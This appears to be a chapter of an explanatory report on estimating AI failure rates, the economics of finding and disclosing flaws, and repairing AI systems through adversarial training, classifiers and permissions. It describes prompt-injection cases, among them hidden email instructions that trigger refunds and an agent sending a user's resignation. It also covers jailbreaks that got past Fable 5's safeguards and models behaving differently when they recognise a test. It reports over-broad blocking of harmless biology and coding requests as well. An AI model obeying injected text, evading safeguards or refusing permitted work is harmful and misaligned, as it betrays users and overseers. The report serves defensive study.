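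Published results don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response, which is the more relevant rate for users.

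Testers' messages also differ from users' messages. Kaur used a program to compare two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This doesn't make them bad tests, since their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, not everyday use. But there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Without some reason to think the tests resemble what the system will face, finding no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use.

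The estimates also leave out any failure that the tests couldn't have produced. Böhme gives the example of an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, and its estimate of the residual risk won't include it. Similarly, if no test in the airline's grid includes an attachment, the 0.9% doesn't cover failures that attachments cause.

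Testing also leaves undiscovered any failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 clean verdicts put the true failure rate below 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This adjustment is easy when the judge misses failures at random, but hard when it consistently misses one kind. For instance, a judge that reads only the assistant's replies could miss every refund the assistant issues without mentioning it.

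Finally, as Kaur notes, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A clean result is then weaker evidence than these formulas imply.

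## Whether finding flaws makes software safer

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing flaws one at a time makes attacks on ordinary software less common. Suppose the airline's testers find that an instruction hidden in an email can trigger an improper refund, and the developers repair the refund tool. The same question applies to that repair, even though it seems to make the airline's money safer.

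The case for doing so rests on four premises:

- testers find the flaws that real attackers would otherwise find;
- somebody can fix those flaws;
- the fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws;
- each fix lowers the total danger, and doesn't just send attackers on to the next flaw.

If one of these is false, finding flaws may achieve little. It can also do harm, because attackers can learn from a published fix what to try on machines that don't have it yet.

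### When disclosing a flaw does more harm than good

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a researcher who has just found a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher tells the vendor, the vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of this public phase *P*. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw costs nothing unless an attacker finds it too. In that case there is a secret phase of attacks, costing *S*, until someone notices and the public phase begins anyway. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

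*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If the public phase would cost $1 million and the secret phase $200,000, disclosure pays only when *p* is above 83%.

The value of *p* depends on how many flaws there are. If a program contains 1,000 equally obscure flaws and people will find 100 of them during its lifetime, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular one is at most 10%. If the number of flaws is practically unlimited, *p* is close to zero and removing one flaw changes almost nothing. So if testing doesn't noticeably reduce that number, testers are unlikely to be finding the same flaws as attackers.

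Rescorla used a public database of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) to test whether the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities was running out. He found no significant decline in the rate of discovery for any of the four systems he examined (versions of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux). When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Under the interpretation of the data most favourable to disclosure, it took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

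Even then, Rescorla doubted that disclosure was worthwhile, because most people would rather bear a cost later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is justified only if an attacker finding the flaw first would cost at least 12% more than disclosing it. At a rate of 12%, it would have to cost at least 52% more. He thought even a 12% difference in cost was unlikely. By one estimate, secretly exploited flaws came to light after about a month, while many users took much longer to install a fix.

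A critic in a 2004 mailing-list thread with the same title, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied that this overlooks automated attacks. A worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, could quickly do enormous damage if it used a flaw known only to its author. Attacks during the secret phase could then easily do more damage than Rescorla's thresholds require.

In his formula, Rescorla also assumed that fixing a flaw reveals it, but he acknowledged that the balance changes if a vendor can fix flaws quietly. The airline can do this because it runs the only copy of its assistant and can repair it for every customer at once. With *P* close to zero, almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the repair, although the airline still has to pay for finding the flaw.

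### Old flaws run out slowly

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the search for depletion on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They used the project's record of code changes to determine when each flaw entered the system and when it was fixed.

People reported 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, and 87 of them had been in the code since before the study began. Of the 86 old flaws included in a comparison of the study's two halves, people reported 58 in the first half and 28 in the second, a drop unlikely to occur by chance. A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws, which implies that roughly 40 remained.

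The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took more than two and a half years to be found. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted faster depletion, but Ozment later told readers to use the slower estimate.

The results for OpenBSD conflict less with Rescorla's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. The decline in OpenBSD became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had only about three years of data on FreeBSD and Red Hat, though he had nearly seven on Windows and Solaris. The same statistical test showed a decline at the very end of each of his data sets, but he discounted it because he couldn't count flaws that nobody had found yet.

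Neither study measured how hard people were looking for flaws, so reports could have fallen because there were fewer flaws to find or because people searched less. Ozment and Schechter also left out improvements in OpenBSD's design that made the remaining flaws less dangerous, so they may have underestimated how much safer the system became.

New code also brings new flaws. People found 73 flaws of any age in the first seven six-month periods of the OpenBSD study and 60 in the last seven, a difference that could easily be chance. For old flaws alone, the figures were 55 and 29. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both had become less vulnerable, but that newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. So fixing flaws does seem to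 make long-maintained software safer overall, provided developers don't add new flaws as quickly as they remove old ones.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Counting how often different people discover the same flaw is a more direct way to check whether testers find what attackers would find. Two 2017 studies did this, and the main rates they reported differ by a factor of about two to four.

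In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported before they became public. These made up 195 of 1,798 flaws in Google's Chrome browser (10.8%) and 77 of 352 in its Android operating system (21.9%). The overall rate, which also covered the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL, was 12.7%. The paper's first version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it had counted repeated reports from Google's own testing program as rediscoveries.

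In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records from a private group that looks for software flaws and builds exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The records covered more than 200 exploits over 14 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. Over the 14 years, they found about 40%.

These studies measure different kinds of overlap. Herr and colleagues mostly compared people who report flaws to vendors and may use similar tools. Ablon and Bogart measured how much of an exploit builder's collection the public discovers, which is closer to the question at issue. They suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods.

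Some of the gap also comes from the choice of statistic. The 5.76% is a median over one-year periods, and the stock included flaws whose status the group no longer knew. Ablon and Bogart followed 127 exploits whose flaws were known to be either public or still secret. A quarter of these flaws became public within about 18 months, equivalent to 17% a year at a steady rate. That is well within the range Herr and colleagues found.

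The rate matters a great deal. Suppose developers fix 100 flaws, and each would otherwise have had the same chance of rediscovery every year. The fixes would forestall roughly this many rediscoveries:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Within one year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 23 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 67 | 89 |

Some rediscoverers would report the flaw instead of exploiting it, so the number of attacks prevented is smaller. Even so, the rate can decide whether disclosure is worthwhile under Rescorla's formula. Over ten years at the 5% rate, ignoring discounting, disclosure is worthwhile only if the secret phase would cost at least about 1.5 times as much as the public phase. At the 20% rate, the secret phase has to cost only 12% as much.

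Both studies predate language models that are good at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Herr and colleagues noted that attackers are more likely to use a tool that is widely available. Rediscovery is therefore probably more common now, at least for flaws that a model can find easily. More frequent rediscovery makes finding those flaws first more valuable to defenders but leaves less time to fix them.

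### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, reports flaws to the people who maintain the code, and publishes a ledger of the results.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in September for the security company VulnCheck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives figures for November.

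| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as disclosed to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the number of disclosed flaws grew by nearly 3,000 and the number of fixes by 15. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes both the volume and the quality of the findings.

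Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings exaggerates the problem, though, because most of those findings are candidates that no person has checked. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The ledger also seems to omit some open-source fixes. In September, Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings, about twice as many as the ledger, though this was still only about a fifth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by then.

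Checking findings and repairing flaws are both bottlenecks. Anthropic says it is limited by how many findings its staff can check before reporting them. Maintainers then have to understand each report, write a repair and test it. Early in the project, eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

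eWeek noted that the standard 90-day period between reporting a flaw and publishing it had only just begun for many of those 530. That explanation no longer holds for them. Even if all 217 fixes in the November ledger came from that first batch, maintainers would have fixed fewer than half of it.

Wrong or exaggerated reports also take up maintainers' time. Among findings graded by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that open-source projects can join, and VulnCheck says it leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

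Companies with large security teams have coped better. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Krebs on Security (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. Whether somebody can fix a flaw therefore depends heavily on who owns the software. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too little detail for outsiders to understand why maintainers had patched so few flaws.

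### Which flaws attackers get to first

Slow repairs matter most when attackers work quickly. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. A two-week repair would finish about a week sooner if work began on the day of discovery, but many reports have to be checked first, and users still have to install the fix. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could also have found those flaws before they were reported.

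The technology site Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and puts the share that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before. If the share has stayed level while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, to around 1,400. Finding more flaws has therefore not yet visibly reduced exploitation, although exploitation might have been higher without it.

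At that rate, a team that fixed 100 recorded flaws at random would, on average, fix only one or two that attackers use. Which flaws it fixes first can therefore matter more than how many it fixes.

VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic by November and knew of attacks that used two of them. At the general rate, attackers would have used about six. The difference could mean that fixes arrived in time, that the models find flaws attackers have little use for, or that attackers haven't used them yet. With numbers this small, it could also be chance.

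### A signature scheme that nobody had deployed

Cryptography provides the strongest case that attacks help defenders. Designers publish encryption and signature schemes so that other experts can try to break them before anyone relies on them.

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) says that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

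Cryptographers usually measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking it. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

All four premises hold here. The design was public, so a hostile cryptographer could have found the same weakness. The designers could remedy it completely by withdrawing the scheme. Nobody had deployed it, so there were no users to update, no race against attackers, and almost no harm in what Rescorla calls the public phase. A standards body considers only a limited number of candidates, so removing a weak one makes a real difference to what people will eventually use.

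The same attack would have been much harder to deal with after deployment, because every product using HAWK would have needed a replacement. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the attack. Surviving public attack justifies some confidence in a design, but a new kind of attacker may still break it.

### Penetrate and patch

Developers can rarely withdraw software that is already in use, so they usually fix each flaw as it is found. Security engineers call this "penetrate and patch", usually as a criticism, because it removes individual flaws but not the design or working habits that produced them.

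Rescorla cites an argument by Anderson that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally obscure flaws, and an attacker needs 100 hours on average to find any one of them. If the defenders find and fix 500, the attacker will need 200 hours. Working at the attacker's pace, the defenders would need about 69,000 hours to find those 500 flaws, and would delay each attacker by only 100 hours. This may still be worthwhile if there are thousands of attackers, but it is an inefficient way to slow down one determined group. The defenders do much better when the program has few flaws, since they have a realistic chance of finding them all.

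Developers can instead prevent a whole class of flaws at once. On OpenMRS, for example, more than half of the flaws that students found by exploring were cross-site scripting. A tool for building web pages that treats whatever users type as plain text by default would prevent most flaws of that kind, including those nobody has found. OpenBSD's developers similarly added protections that make memory-handling errors harder to exploit.

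Formal verification goes further than testing, which always leaves some risk. Engineers write down a property that a program must have, then construct a mathematical proof that the program has it, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits.

Proving that software is free of certain flaws used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. If AI can do most of this work, developers may be able to rule out some kinds of flaw for less than it would cost to keep looking for them.

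However, these proofs hold only within their stated limits. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error, but only if the programs do one thing at a time and the input is no larger than a set size. It doesn't cover flaws unrelated to memory. Someone also has to choose which property to prove, and an attacker may look for a weakness that nobody thought to rule out.

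Attacks can help with that choice by revealing new failure modes for designers to rule out. In the 2004 discussion with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein argued that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds conclusive solutions. In his paper, Rescorla mainly doubted the value of publishing new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and he thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

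Trying to prove that code is secure can expose flaws in it, just as attacking it can. In some of the 123 libraries, Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

The airline could use both methods. It is hard to repair the language model so that it never obeys hidden instructions, but the refund tool is ordinary code with a rule that someone can write down. The developers could prove that the tool never pays a customer whom the policy excludes, whatever request the assistant sends. They would still need to test whether the policy is right and whether the customer records the tool uses are accurate.

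## Turning failures found in AI systems into defences

Even if the airline proves its refund tool correct, the assistant may obey instructions hidden in an email. A stranger could use the same weakness to make the assistant send out another passenger's itinerary. The developers can repair the system in several places, but almost every repair makes it worse for honest customers in some way.

### What each repair changes

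Further training changes the model's parameters so that it learns to read an email without following instructions in it. The distinction is subtle for the airline's assistant, because honest customers also email to ask for refunds, and a model that learned to disregard instructions too broadly would start ignoring these customers.

A filter works without changing the model. It is a separate program, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks what goes in or comes out and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Suppose the airline receives 100,000 emails a month, 20 of which hide an instruction. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of honest emails turns away about 380 customers. One that wrongly blocks 0.05% turns away about 50, which is still more than the 20 attacks it could stop.

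Changing permissions or system design limits the damage when someone fools the model. The airline could allow refunds only to the original payment card, or require staff to approve any refund above $200. These limits needn't make the model refuse legitimate requests, though some customers will wait longer.

A usage limit restricts how often people can try something, or who can try it. It works best against attackers who need many attempts. An attacker can get around a per-sender limit by using new email addresses, and a travel agent with 50 bookings a day might reach it by accident.

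Developers can also decide not to release the system, which in effect refuses everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic released one of them, Claude Fable 5, to the public with new guardrails. Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew after researchers and developers objected. Hidden limits make wrong refusals harder to count because users can't report a refusal they don't know about.

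Developers can also withhold part of a system. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A weaker model answered the blocked questions instead. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic was therefore probably willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the questions that the first filter blocked.

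### How adversarial training works

In adversarial training, developers collect attacks, usually ones that have worked against the model, and produce the reply it should have given to each. They adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more likely, then attack the new version and repeat the process.

The training has to balance two aims, which a simple formula can express:

total error = error on ordinary tasks + *λ* × error on attacks

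The number *λ* sets how much weight training puts on resisting attacks. A larger *λ* risks making the model worse at other tasks. If the developers trained only on jailbreaks, the model could reach zero error by refusing every request.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind prepared the training data for Gemini 2.5:

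1. The team generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email and had access to invented private information.
2. Attack programs planted instructions in the material that the model retrieved. The team kept thousands that worked, for example by making the model send the private information to an attacker.
3. For each successful attack, the team ran the model again with a warning placed after the untrusted material. It discarded any reply that still followed the attacker and used the rest as training examples.

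The third step trains the model to respond without a warning as it already does when given one. Because the training examples are similar to the model's usual replies, they are less likely to change its other behaviour. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability.

### Repairing the failure mode or only the examples

A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training data without learning much about others. Suppose a team knows ten families of attack, each of which succeeds 60% of the time. It trains the model on eight families and holds out the other two. Afterwards, attacks from the eight succeed 5% of the time and attacks from the held-out two succeed 45% of the time. The average over all ten is

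(8 × 5% + 2 × 45%) / 10 = 13%

A team that retested only with the eight families would report a 5% attack success rate. Even 13% understates the risk if attackers can choose their method, because they will move to a family that works 45% of the time.

This test works only if the team holds out whole families. If it had set aside a random fifth of the attacks from all ten families, every family would have appeared in training. The held-out attacks would then have succeeded about 5% of the time, and the team would have missed the problem.

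Shi and colleagues similarly held out tools. Their training data included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused a calendar tool. They then ran three attack programs against the new model. Each pair of figures in this table gives the success rate against Gemini 2.0, then the rate against Gemini 2.5.

| Attack program | Email tool (in training) | Calendar tool (held out) |
|---|---|---|
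| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

On average, the repair seems to have carried over completely, since success across the three attack programs fell by about 47 percentage points with each tool. But TAP, which uses a language model to refine its attacks, still succeeded about 95% of the time with the calendar tool, and an attacker needs only the best program.

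The same three programs had supplied the training data, so the study doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 resists unfamiliar methods. It also can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models differed in other ways.

The model looked much more robust on Google's static test set of 1,799 prompts. These contained attacks built against Gemini 2.0, and all involved tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate on this set fell from 92% to 18%, and Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without adaptive attacks.

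The warning from the third step was a strong defence by itself. With the calendar tool, it cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Combining it with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. However, because the warning is an instruction not to reveal private information, it could stop users from sharing some with a person they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works well against their simple one-step attacks but might do worse against longer ones.

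Some repairs seem to carry over much better to attacks they weren't trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that adjusts selected internal parts of a model. When the harmful training examples were all plain requests without jailbreaks, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training examples raised this only to 96.6%. Both versions let through about 98% of benign requests but refused about 10% of the requests in a separate test of wrongful refusals. Passing a test on unseen families of attacks also doesn't guarantee that a defence will withstand an attacker who studies it, as adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed.

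Tuning a repair on several benchmarks can help it generalise to new ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a repair that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring repair also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Repairs tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

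The search for attacks needs variety too, but programs rewarded only for success tend to repeat one trick. *Active Attacks* (2025) addresses this by periodically retraining the target on the attacks found so far, so that the attacking program has to look for new ones.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Developers can replace a filter without retraining the model it protects. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested how well this works when developers have seen only a few examples of a new jailbreak. Retraining a filter on those examples made both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks succeed substantially less often, while wrongly refused requests rose modestly. Automatically generating many similar attacks from the examples was important to this result.

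Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained using written rules about which content is allowed. A model generates many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic used these examples to train one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the protected model's answers. The two classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could have been due to chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

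In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a defended model, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. By the end of the week, the 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them had answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

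*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced further jailbreaks to the practice of checking questions and answers separately, which let attackers hide harmful content that was recognisable only when the two were read together. Anthropic built an "exchange" classifier that judges each answer in the light of the question, rather than training the same two classifiers on the new attacks. It then developed two versions that needed less computation. Testers in a bounty programme attacked each system, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

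| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The redesign probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the rates suggest. If the old design and the first exchange classifier were equally easy to break, a gap this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and a rate that low would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But this calculation treats attempts as independent, and the protected models, questions and payments varied.

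The final version takes little compute because a simple formula first screens every conversation using the model's internal activity, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier.

The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Anthropic rebuilt the old design for this comparison, the copy refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the redesign, perhaps the threshold Anthropic set for blocking.

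Testers found no universal jailbreak in the final version in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none in the two-stage version either, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The numbers in the table therefore depend partly on who took part.

### An urgent repair to Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The US government then placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

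The 99% figure covers one known technique, like the 5% in the example with ten families. Anthropic gives no figure for related techniques. It defends against those partly with a "safety margin", setting the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary then unlocks only requests of this kind.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique got no further than this, since weaker models could find the same flaws. The safety margin burdens honest users even when no one is attacking.

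### Repairs at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for the agent in the Atlas web browser. The agent can click and type for the user, so a malicious web page or email could make it misuse any account the user has open.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, this model tests it in a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act, and then revises it. In one demonstration, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

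After its attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent to resist them, gave the new version to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after these changes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, give it narrow instructions, and check what it is about to do before confirming. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, which makes a competing browser, considers all AI-powered browsers vulnerable to prompt injection.

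Microsoft's team imitates real attacks on whole products, which widens the choice of repairs. For instance, the video product's outdated component needed an update, and retraining the model would not have fixed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their eight lessons with case studies but don't measure how often attacks succeed before and after repairs.

### Training on findings uses up the test

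Once a team has trained a system on the attacks it found, it can't use them to estimate how the system will handle new ones. Attacks held out of training solve this problem at first. But each time the team uses them to choose the best-scoring version, it favours versions that were partly lucky, so the score becomes too optimistic.

The agents in Chen's study proposed 1,601 repairs, and in 26 cases an agent reran an old one to try for a better score. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading repairs, then tested the chosen one in simulated conversations they had not used to make the choice. A team with ten families of attack could similarly train on six, use two to choose between versions, and save the last two for a single final test.

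### Hiding a symptom and leaving its cause

After training on the refund emails, the airline's assistant might ignore hidden instructions about refunds but still obey those about itineraries. The developers can check by changing one thing at a time. They could move the same instruction from the email to an attachment, then put it back in the email and change what it asks for. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction in either test, the training has not removed the cause of the failure.

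Testing can find failures that developers can't fully fix. For example, nobody can reliably stop a model from following instructions in text it should only read. Developers can still limit what an assistant may do after it reads something written by a stranger. If it can't send money or private information at that point, a successful prompt injection does much less harm. Shi and colleagues recommend combining such limits with adversarial training, so that the system's security doesn't depend on the model alone.

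### Who learns about an attack, and when

Published attacks help defenders test their own systems, but attackers can read them too. A developer that hosts its own model can protect all its users at once, as the airline can. But the Gray Swan contest showed that the same attack often works on other companies' models, so a developer that publishes an attack as soon as its own repair is ready may expose those companies' users.

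Staged disclosure reduces this risk. The finder first tells the developer privately, the developer repairs its system and warns other developers whose systems have the same weakness, and the details become public later or not at all. Developers can also pay people to attack a system before its release. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system.

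In 2026, Anthropic and several partners drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. The scale adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to obtain. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score for ease of obtaining it, so publishing one before anyone has fixed the weakness it exploits can raise its severity. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new rates zero overall, however widely it has spread.

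Private reporting works only if the developer responds. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak he had reported to the company still worked and that nobody had answered his emails.

Public claims can also be wrong. Kovacs reports on the trade site SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only publicly available information. If an independent body could rerun such attacks, outsiders would not have to rely on either side's account.

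### Where the comparison with software patches fails

Unlike a patch to a few lines of code, retraining can change behaviour that had nothing to do with the flaw.

Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly damaged general ability, but scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points in five of them. The tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points, and each drop on its own could be due to chance. A drop in all ten cases is harder to attribute to chance, even though some of the comparisons used the same original model. Repairing one failure can also make another worse, so when the researchers applied the method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they tested all ten failures together.

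Later training can undo a repair, too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that adapting a model to a new task can remove its safety training even when the new data is harmless. If the airline trained its repaired assistant on a year of ordinary customer emails, it would have to rerun its security tests. It would also need to repeat both the training and the tests several times, because Fraser and colleagues found that safety results varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the set-up.

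The comparison with software patching is weakest for models whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Neither a software company nor a model's developer can force people to install a fix. Most users have a reason to patch their software, since an unpatched computer puts its owner at risk, but someone who wants to misuse a model has a reason to keep the old version.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Most of its other defences, such as filters, permissions and usage limits, are part of the system around the model, so whoever runs a copy can leave them out. The effects of safety training are in the weights themselves, but further training can remove them. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model would be acceptable without any of these protections.
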